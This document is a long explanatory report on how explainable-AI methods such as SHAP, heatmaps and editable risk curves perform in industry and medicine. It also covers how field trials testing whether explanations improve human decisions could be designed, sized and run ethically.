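| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
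| Best | Best | 86.0 |

Yield was 47.8 points higher with both of the best machines than with the two worst, so this figure does not measure the gain over normal production. The published 21.7% reduction in yield loss is measured against the average of the earlier batches, which was 82.1. The best batch was 17.9 points above that average. The group with both changes gained 3.9 of those points, or about 22%.

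The 21.7% figure is the less reliable of the two results. Yields had a standard deviation of 12.3 points between batches, and about half of the earlier batches had scored above 85.5, so six wafers from one batch could easily beat the average by 3.9 points even if no machine had been changed. The difference within the batch is much harder to dismiss, and the company's experts found likely physical causes for it. The poor implantation machines were prone to particles that ruin chips, and one type of etching machine scratched the wafers while loading them.

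Nearly all of the gain came from etching, although SHAP had ranked implantation first. Senoner and colleagues explain that production had used the worst implantation machines more often than the worst etching machines. The ranking therefore shows where past variation came from, which is not necessarily where a repair will most improve the next batch.

Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another transistor chip whose low yield nobody had been able to explain. The model pointed to two etching processes, and the engineers changed both. Yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June. No part of production kept the old routing for comparison, so other changes in the factory may have contributed. The company had also picked a product that was doing badly and might have recovered somewhat on its own.

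### How much of the gain came from SHAP

Traditional methods found only half of the problem. Only one of the 3,614 measurements, from process 25, had a correlation above 0.25 with yield. LASSO, a regression method, kept that measurement but discarded everything from the etching process. A decision tree did not flag the worst etching machine. For the second product, LASSO discarded every measurement, and the company's usual combination of correlations and expert knowledge had also missed the two processes.

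These comparisons favour using a model that can capture complicated relationships, along with some way of summarising the model, but they do not show that the summary had to be SHAP. The worst machines were so far behind that a simple table of average yields by machine might also have revealed them.

Hitachi ABB's experiment varied which machines processed the wafers, so it tested the chosen actions and not the effect of showing explanations to staff. The study of factory workers with heatmaps did vary what people saw. Nobody knows which machines the same engineers would have suspected if they had spent the same time on the problem without SHAP.

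The method also cannot identify a cause that never varies in the data. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, for example, the data contain no batches baked at the right one, so no analysis of those data can identify the oven as the cause. Engineers have to vary the temperature deliberately to find out.

### Faults in the model itself

Engineers also use explanations to find out whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. In the best-known case, a US research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data showed this pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so using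 the rule to send such patients home could have killed them.

The rule came from an interpretable model, not from the neural network the team wanted to use. The network was the most accurate model, but nobody could read it. Both were trained on the same kind of data, and the team concluded that the network must have learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it for asthma but not what else might be wrong. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They withheld it from the planned clinical trial and chose a simpler model, although on one dataset the network had scored 0.86 and the simpler model 0.77 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance).

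Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable alternatives they tried (0.857, against 0.846 for one common method). Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw any of these curves.

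Deleting the asthma curve leaves the underlying fault in place. As *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) points out, the model estimated patients' chances of survival with normal hospital care, while its users wanted to know the chances of survival at home. Any condition that had led to extra care could distort the estimate, including conditions nobody thinks to check.

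*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing such curves and how two physicians used it. In a model of sepsis risk in children, one of them flattened a dip in risk at temperatures of 103–104°F that may have reflected delayed treatment. In the pneumonia model, the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been similar to that of patients 30 years younger. They judged these edits by medical knowledge, not by what later happened to patients. That seems sensible when a missed case could be fatal, but an expert can also delete a real pattern because it looks odd, just as Tapestry's allocators rejected good recommendations for reasons they found convincing.

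Seven data scientists who tried the tool had all seen implausible patterns in models they built at work. Two had to remove such patterns because lenders must give rejected applicants reasons, and an applicant may call to ask why a higher income counted against her. A legal duty to explain decisions can therefore require engineers to change the model itself. Another participant said that smoothing out small bumps in the company's models had made them more accurate in use.

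### When an explanation misleads the engineer

A heatmap can misrepresent an image model, whereas risk curves are exact when the model consists of them. In a well-known 2019 case, a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the model recognised horses partly by the watermark.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps justify such conclusions. They trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had one, and in the third, none did. The models trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was equally common for both animals.

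All five heatmap methods strongly highlighted the watermark for every model, even models trained only on pictures without one. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the heatmaps gave that area, while whether the model had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't depend on the model.

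Suppose a company checks 100 image models, ten of which rely on a watermark, and heatmaps highlight the watermark in 90% of models whether or not they rely on it. Engineers who investigate those 90 models will find nine faulty ones, the same one-in-ten rate as if they had picked models at random. A better test would be to remove the watermark from some pictures and check whether the predictions change.

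Engineers can run that test only if they already suspect the watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using dog-breed classifiers. None of the three types of explanation tested helped people detect a misleading clue they had not been told about. Among people who had been warned, only one type helped, and only for visible clues. That type measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has defined in advance.

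Agreement between explanation methods is not a reliable sign that they are correct either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested methods on features inside a model by changing the features and measuring the effect. Methods that agreed with one another were no more likely to match the measured effects. This matters for current practice because Anthropic reports experimenting with features of this type, among other methods, when investigating the behaviour of its language model Claude Opus 4.6.

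These findings come from experiments. There are fewer reports of explanations misleading engineers on the job. One news engineer asked a chatbot to help find faults in a recommendation model. The chatbot's suggestions led to "so many goose chases" that the work probably took longer than it would have without help.

### How common the practice is

Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed that engineer and 14 other people at nine news organisations for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*. None of the organisations said that it used explanation algorithms. Engineers mostly looked for faults by hand, for example by picking a few users and checking what the system recommended to them. At one organisation, the system linked a report of arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors could see that this recommendation might be inappropriate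 without knowing how the model had produced it.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study, gives a different impression. It draws on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Where organisations used explanations, the readers were mostly engineers checking a model before release, and seldom the people affected by it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review, reports that practitioners increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to their own needs. The news organisations may be behind other organisations, or have less at stake than a bank. Many of the 2019 interviewees worked for members of a non-profit that promotes good practice in AI, so they may have been unusually interested in explanations.

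Many people who use explanations don't know how good those explanations are. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen had wanted to find faults in a model, and only three mentioned regulatory compliance. Eight had either not tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 found explanations moderately or significantly helpful.

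Such opinions are weak evidence of better performance. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which covers 3,735 interactions between people and AI, explanations based on the same theory as SHAP made analysts more confident but no more accurate.

### Reliability and running costs

Explanations might also help engineers prevent breakdowns or find faults faster. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied a related question at a large American truck fleet. In March 2020 the fleet gave its technicians an AI tool that warned of likely engine failures and named the problem, such as a coolant leak. The tool used only sensor data that the technicians could already see.

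Breakdowns and repairs did not become significantly less frequent, but the researchers estimated savings of $240–480 per truck per year, mostly because technicians avoided unnecessary repairs when there was no warning. Repair costs had risen in the meantime, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of what would have happened at constant costs. It also measures the value of the warnings, not of the few words that explain them. Still, it suggests that counting only breakdowns could miss much of a tool's benefit.

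The time needed to calculate explanations varies widely. In the semiconductor study, an ordinary office computer produced the SHAP values for 957 batches in about a second. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed an insurer that wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. When the insurer let it finish, the results were often unusual drivers who influenced every customer's premium but were not similar to any of the customers.

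The time people need to review explanations can be a bigger constraint than the computing needed to produce them. Another company used heatmaps to check a model that detects drivers' smiles. Engineers could learn from the heatmaps for a single video, but the company had 100 million frames and no meaningful way to average their heatmaps. Looking at each heatmap for one second would take more than three years without a break.

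Some methods need specialists from the start. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes models that identify concepts chosen by specialists and base their predictions on them. When specialists corrected the concepts a model had identified in knee X-rays, its assessments of arthritis improved significantly. But specialists must first label examples of each concept, and the labels are often of little use for a new task.

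Explanations also need updating when a model changes. If a lender retrains its credit model and adds a measure of how regular an applicant's income is, somebody has to write a sentence about that measure for the refusal letter, have a lawyer check it and get it translated. Retraining can also change the SHAP values, so an applicant whose circumstances have not changed may receive different reasons.

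According to *TRACE* (2026), auditors cannot use existing tools to find out what share of a system's decisions the organisation can currently explain, or whether that share is falling. The paper proposes its own framework to fill this gap, so it may overstate the problem. Adding another tool also creates difficulties. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of how organisations monitor models in use, reports that monitoring tools are hard to connect to existing systems and to keep maintainable.

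### Why published cases are mostly successes

Published engineering cases probably make explanations look more useful than they are, because companies and journals have little reason to publish a SHAP analysis that found nothing. Suppose 50 factories try the method, ten reduce their yield loss by 20% and the other 40 gain nothing. If only the ten successes are published, readers will expect a 20% reduction, although the average across all 50 factories is 4%.

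The people who report successes often designed the method themselves, as with the semiconductor study, the pneumonia curves and the tool for editing them. They have the skill to make it work, which an ordinary engineering team may lack. Failures are more common in interviews such as those by Bhatt and colleagues, who describe companies without naming them. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been keener to answer their survey.

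Some of the successes may also be mistaken. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier cases in which a heatmap seemed to reveal a fault, because it might have highlighted the same area in a model without the fault. Cases in which an explanation makes a faulty model look reasonable are even harder to count, because the engineers release the model and have no fault to report.

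## Why field studies are scarce and which designs could supply the missing evidence

Most papers on explainable AI don't test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject in Scopus, a database of scientific literature. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported a study with people.

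The real share must be higher, because the search would have missed an abstract saying that radiologists read chest X-rays with and without heatmaps, which contains none of those phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7%. Another review, cited in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), found user studies in 22% of 312 papers published between 2014 and 2020, which is probably closer to the real share.

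Few user studies take place where people use the system. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 user studies published up to January 2024. Of the 46 that were purely quantitative experiments, at least 22 ran on crowdsourcing platforms and only one ran in the field, where people tried a system in their daily lives for four days. Some of the 36 mixed-methods studies may also have been field studies, but the review does not sort them by setting.

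The evidence from hospitals looks slightly better. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) found 16 studies that asked hospital staff what they thought of AI advice with explanations. Four took place after the hospital had introduced the system and one shortly before, while the other 11 used prototypes or unfinished systems. The review covers only qualitative research, so it would not include a randomised trial. It does show that *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* makes too strong a claim when it reports that a meta-analysis of 62 clinical studies found none that assessed faithfulness, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings.

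Many studies are also small. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found an average of 34.5 participants per study across 82 healthcare studies. About half of the quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

### What keeps researchers out of the field

Field studies need an organisation that will let researchers into its daily work and staff who will tolerate the disruption. Employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg tested a tool that predicted how long people would stay unemployed. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports that caseworkers found the extra questionnaire cumbersome and largely refused to complete it until supervisors made it almost compulsory. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) suggests giving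 experts a simpler or partial version of their task, which saves time and attracts more volunteers. However, such a study no longer observes experts doing their normal work.

Results can take years. The Fribourg researchers followed job seekers for 12 months to see who found work, and then followed their earnings for another 24. A company may have replaced its model by then. Some outcomes can never be observed, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

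The law rules out some comparisons. A lender that must give reasons for refusing credit cannot withhold them from a random half of its rejected applicants. It may also worry that a trial will produce written proof that its explanations mislead people. The duty to give reasons does not normally cover the display of factors shown to employees, so trials with employees carry less legal risk than trials with the people the decisions affect.

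Companies that do take part often limit what researchers can publish. Researchers tested explanations on fraud analysts at a large online retailer but withheld the company's name so that they could discuss the results in detail. Hitachi ABB disguised its chip yields, and Netflix published only selected measures. Omitting measures is a more serious problem than withholding a name because it may hide a harmful side effect.

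Academics have weak incentives to run field studies. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that machine-learning conferences most clearly reward projects that both invent a new method and deploy it. A careful test of an old method scores badly for novelty, and researchers often treat deployment as the finish line. As Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) describe in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, the result is many general-purpose explanation methods tested on benchmark data and crowd workers, with no particular user or decision in mind.

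Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these obstacles matters. The academic obstacle may be the easiest to remove, because conferences set their own rules. Wilder and Zhou want conferences to require authors to state whether they publicly registered their plans before collecting data.

### Varying the prediction and the explanation separately

A trial that compares an explained AI system with no system at all tests a bundled treatment. Researchers can take the bundle apart with a factorial trial, which varies the prediction and the explanation independently. Let each letter stand for a group's average result, such as its share of correct decisions:

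| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | A | C |
| Prediction | B | D |

effect of the prediction alone = B − A

effect of adding an explanation to it = D − B

interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

The interaction shows whether the explanation has a larger effect when people also see the prediction. If highlighted factors help as much without a score, they probably work by drawing attention to useful facts in the file. An office could then highlight those facts without using a model's score.

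Group C can be hard to create because a panel of six factors that all raise someone's risk reveals that the model rated that person high risk, even if the score is hidden. In that case, groups A, B and D are enough to measure what the explanation adds, and omitting group C leaves more cases for each of them.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment with the retailer's fraud analysts, which used this approach. The analysts reviewed past transactions on which the retailer's model had been unsure. In one condition they saw only the transaction data. In another they also saw the model's score, and in three more they saw the score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a third method. Each condition covered 500 transactions. None of the explanations showed any benefit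 beyond the score.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found that explanations made them more accurate, but it differed from the later one in three ways. Half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's actual review queue. Analysts could only accept or reject a transaction, although in their real job they can also pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers also counted errors without considering how much each one cost.

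An analyst who makes fewer errors can still lose a retailer more money. For example, wrongly blocking three orders worth 20 dollars each loses far less than letting through one fraudulent order worth 2,000 dollars. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned, including an estimate of the future business lost when the retailer offends an honest customer.

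Their null result is not conclusive. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The earlier experiment had only three analysts, so it is risky to generalise from either one. The transactions were also old, so the decisions had no effect on customers. The comparison is still a good reason to copy the real job as closely as possible before trusting a result.

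#### Placebo explanations

In two further conditions of the fraud experiment, analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations, which work like a placebo in a drug trial. If people treat any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, a meaningless one should increase agreement with the AI about as much as a real one. If people use explanations to check the advice, only the real one should help them find errors.

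A placebo explanation has to be believable. If analysts notice that the listed reasons are nonsense, they may stop trusting the score too, and the real explanation will look good only because the placebo did harm. A random list can also include a relevant factor by chance. Since placebos deceive the people who read them, they belong in experiments with closed cases, where a bad decision cannot hurt anyone.

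### Randomising half of each caseworker's cases

The Fribourg trial is a good template for a field experiment, although it tested predictions rather than explanations. It covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014. At the first meeting, the caseworker entered information about the job seeker and estimated how long the person would be out of work. A statistical model then forecast the same duration, and the caseworker saw this forecast in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

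The canton wanted caseworkers to give more attention to people forecast to be unemployed for a long time, but the caseworkers gave the extra attention to people with short forecasts. When the model predicted at most 90 days of unemployment, caseworkers who saw the forecast were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. For forecasts of more than 180 days, seeing the forecast made little difference. The share of people with short forecasts who found work within three months rose by almost 7 percentage points, with no sign that they ended up in worse-paid jobs.

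The estimates caseworkers wrote down beforehand are evidence against the explanation that they simply prefer easy cases. In the half without forecasts, they did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. Seeing a short forecast raised the chance of an early meeting by about 13 percentage points when the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment, but had almost no effect when she had expected three to six months.

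Arni and Körtner think the forecast gave supervisors a standard for judging caseworkers. If the model predicts 60 days of unemployment and the person is still unemployed after 120, the caseworker appears to have done too little, so caseworkers put in extra effort where the target is within reach. This explanation fits the pattern, but the trial did not vary what supervisors could see. Hiding the forecast from supervisors in some cases would test the explanation directly.

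The forecasts were also poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. Caseworkers still changed their behaviour, so a change in behaviour is not evidence that the information was good.

An office could test explanations in this way by showing the forecast in every case and the reasons for it in a random half. Researchers could then use the caseworker's first estimate to check whether the reasons moved her towards the forecast, and the later outcome to check whether she should have moved. The researchers at the six job centres had no first estimates.

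Offices don't normally ask for a first estimate, and asking for one may affect the result, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. Researchers could ask for an estimate in a random subset of cases and check whether the explanations have a different effect in those cases.

Explanations given for one half of the cases can also affect decisions in the other half. A caseworker who learns from explanations that the model exaggerates the risk for graduates will remember this when she sees a score without an explanation. This makes the two halves more alike and hides part of the effect. Limited time can instead make the effect look larger than it is. If she makes time for an extra meeting with someone in one half by cancelling a meeting with someone in the other, the gap between the halves grows by two meetings, although the total has not changed.

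### Reliance changes when someone is watching

Another difficulty is that people may behave differently if they know a manager will see how often they follow an AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelancers on the online labour platform Upwork for what appeared to be an ordinary job. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each first answer, they saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if it differed from theirs.

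A personnel specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chances of a second job at twice the pay. A third of the workers were told that the specialist would see only their accuracy. The others were told that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Only accuracy visible | Reliance also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
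| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible did not choose more carefully when to follow the AI. Their accuracy fell about as much as if they had ignored some suggestions at random. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference. They may have been right to fear being judged for following the AI, because when some of them later scored other workers' profiles, with money at stake for predicting accuracy, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

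The experiment included no explanations, but it matters for any trial that measures reliance. If supervisors receive each employee's override rate, the trial measures how people behave under observation. Monitoring both groups equally keeps the comparison fair, but the result may differ in an unmonitored office, because monitored employees can also use an explanation to justify following the AI if a supervisor asks.

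Researchers can keep individual records from managers and tell employees so. If an organisation intends to monitor people permanently, researchers would do better to vary the monitoring at random, as Almog did, and test whether explanations have the same effect with and without monitoring.

### How many cases a trial needs

Over-reliance is expensive to measure because it can occur only when the AI is wrong. Suppose that explanations reduce it from 30% to 25%. With the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there, a fuller version of the formula used for the Netflix test gives the number of cases needed in each group:

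n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With the rates above,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

These must all be cases in which the AI gives wrong advice. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, each group needs about 12,500 cases in total, or 25,000 for the whole trial. A hundred caseworkers who each decide ten cases a week would need almost half a year.

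A more accurate AI requires a larger study. If it errs in only 2% of cases, each group needs 62,500 cases. One solution is to add test cases with known answers, as the company in the phishing study did by sending its own simulated attacks. This works for emails and could work for archived X-rays, but it is much harder when each case is a person the decision-maker meets face to face.

### Whole offices or single cases

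The calculation assumes that each case adds separate evidence. When researchers assign whole offices to a condition, this is no longer true, because cases in one office share a manager, local habits and a local labour market. The intra-office correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between offices. With m cases per office, the real number of cases has to be divided by the design effect:

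design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

At the six job centres, researchers analysed 5,728 high-risk cases, or about 955 per centre. Nobody has published the correlation between cases in the same centre, but if it was only 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 954 × 0.01 ≈ 10.5. The 5,728 cases would then provide about as much information as 540 independent ones. The equivalent number of independent cases would be lower still because the centres differed greatly in size.

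More cases from the same centres would hardly have helped. At this correlation, six centres can never provide more information than 6 ÷ 0.01 = 600 independent cases, however long the trial runs. The same 5,728 cases spread over 60 centres would have provided as much information as about 2,900 independent cases. More centres would also have eased the limit that six centres place on a permutation test.

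The over-reliance trial would need about 25 such offices in each group. An office with 955 cases has about 95 in which the advice is wrong. This gives a design effect of 1.9, which raises the number of wrong-advice cases needed in each group from 1,250 to about 2,400.

Randomising cases within each caseworker's load avoids this penalty, because every caseworker and every office contributes to both groups. The drawback is that some of the explanations' effect can leak into the comparison cases. If half of it does, the measured effect will be half the true one, and the trial will need four times as many cases to detect it. That is a large increase, but assigning whole offices in the job centre example required ten times as many.

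Randomising cases within each caseworker's workload may be the better way to find out whether explanations have any effect, and randomising many offices may be the better way to measure their full effect. Wilder and Zhou advise randomising whole groups when an office or hospital cannot limit a system to particular people. Randomising individual caseworkers is a compromise between the two designs. It keeps what a caseworker learns from affecting her own comparison cases, but she can still share it with colleagues.

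### When a simple control group is impossible

An organisation that refuses to leave anyone without explanations for long can still introduce them to its offices in stages, in random order. Researchers can then compare offices that already have explanations with those still waiting. Six offices can be assigned to three waves of two in 90 ways, compared with only 20 ways to split them into two equal groups, so a staggered rollout makes chance easier to rule out.

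The design depends on a good adjustment for time, because more offices have explanations in later months. Without it, a recession in the final months could look like an effect of the explanations. The design also works poorly if the benefit takes a year to appear and the last offices start after six months.

Where people open explanations only if they want to, researchers can randomise an encouragement, such as a brief prompt. They then compare people who did and did not get the prompt, which avoids the misleading comparison between people who open explanations and people who don't. Simple arithmetic gives the effect on those whom the prompt persuaded:

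effect of opening = change in the result ÷ change in the share who open

Suppose the prompt raises the share of cases in which people open an explanation from 10% to 30%, and raises accuracy from 80% to 81%. The estimated effect of opening an explanation is then 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the prompt affects accuracy solely by getting people to open explanations. A message such as "Check the reasons before deciding" might make people look at the file more carefully even if they never open the explanation. The estimate also applies only to people who open explanations because of the prompt, and it is very imprecise when there are few of them.

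If an office shows reasons only when the risk score is 0.70 or higher, researchers can also compare decisions just above and below that threshold. People who score 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in the quality of decisions at 0.70 probably comes from the reasons. But if the label also changes from medium to high at that point, researchers cannot separate the two effects. Researchers also learn little about people far from the threshold, such as someone with a score of 0.30.

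The date an office introduces explanations can also serve as a threshold, though a weaker one. Suppose the office's error rate is 14%, 12% and 10% in the three quarters before that date and 9% in the quarter after. The 9% is three points below the earlier average, but one point above the 8% expected if the earlier trend had continued, so the explanations may have increased errors. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to report such trends and any changes in the people served. A similar office without explanations makes a better comparison, as long as the two error rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

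The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will provide a start date of this kind in December 2027. Most credit models released just before that date will be exempt at first, but comparing them with models released just after it would be a weak test of the effect of explanations. Lenders choose when to release a model, and those least able to explain theirs have the strongest reason to release early. Many other duties begin on the same day, so any difference might be due to those instead.

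#### Matched requests

Researchers can test legal compliance from outside by sending matched requests. For example, two people apply for the same loan, identical except that one has 5,000 euros of debt. If the bank refuses only the applicant with debt, the refusal letter should mention the debt. If it instead gives the applicant's short time at their current address as the reason, that explanation is probably wrong. The Swedish researchers who asked insurers about their prices could show how widely the answers varied, but matched requests can also show that an answer is false.

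Researchers can also use pairs of similar customers to test how organisations treat requests. If only one customer in each pair cites the relevant article of the law, comparing the replies over many pairs would show whether people have to know their rights to get a proper answer.

Two real applicants rarely differ only in their debt, and using invented applicants may break the law or the lender's terms. Each application may also appear on someone's credit record, and the bank's model might change between the two requests. A regulator with access to the system can avoid these problems by copying a real file, changing the debt and comparing the reasons the system produces for each version.

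### What a trial should record

A trial doesn't need dozens of measures, but leaving out any of the following makes one of the main claims about explanations hard to judge:

| Claim | Minimum to record |
|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | The person's judgement before seeing the advice; the final decision; whether the advice was right; whether the person opened the explanation; stated trust, reported separately |
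| Regulatory compliance | The exact text sent and the date; what actually decided the case; whether recipients can say what counted against them and how to contest it; an independent review of some refusals, including uncontested ones |
| Performance | Errors, weighted by their cost; time per case; what later happened to the person; the cost of producing and updating the explanations |

These measures should also match what people use the explanation for. Amarasinghe and colleagues note in their paper on public policy that a model may identify a pupil at risk of dropping out without showing what help to offer. One pupil may have no way of getting to school, while another may be being bullied. If an explanation helps a counsellor distinguish these problems, a trial that checks only the risk label will miss that benefit.

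Researchers should publish their main measures and subgroups before the trial begins. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one will look significant on average even if explanations do nothing. A follow-up to the job centre study, for example, could name college education in advance as the factor expected to cause problems. A second positive result would then be much more convincing than the first.

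### The ethics of leaving people without explanations

Medical researchers generally consider random assignment acceptable while experts are unsure which treatment is better. Trials of explanations for employees easily meet that standard. Given the results for high-risk cases at the job centres, the people whose counsellors had no panel may have been better off than those whose counsellors had one.

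A trial should not withhold reasons that the law guarantees, but researchers can compare two lawful ways of giving them. For example, the Swedish employment service could send some people its usual list of factors and others a letter stating the current admission criteria. If the service has good grounds to believe that its usual letter misleads people, it should correct the letter first and use the trial to choose between honest alternatives.

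The employees in a trial need protection as well. Northwestern University's ethics committee worried that Almog's workers could suffer if public feedback on their profiles revealed how much they had used AI. Almog asked the affected workers whether they wanted this information included, and left it out for everyone after about 30% objected. Employees are less free to object than freelancers on a short job, so their individual results should stay out of personnel files, even if the employer paid for the study.

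Wilder and Zhou argue that researchers have an ethical duty to participants to learn as much as possible from a trial, and that a trial too small to detect a plausible effect may waste the effort of everyone involved. By that standard, an employment service that can recruit only six offices should randomise cases within those offices or find partners before starting the trial.
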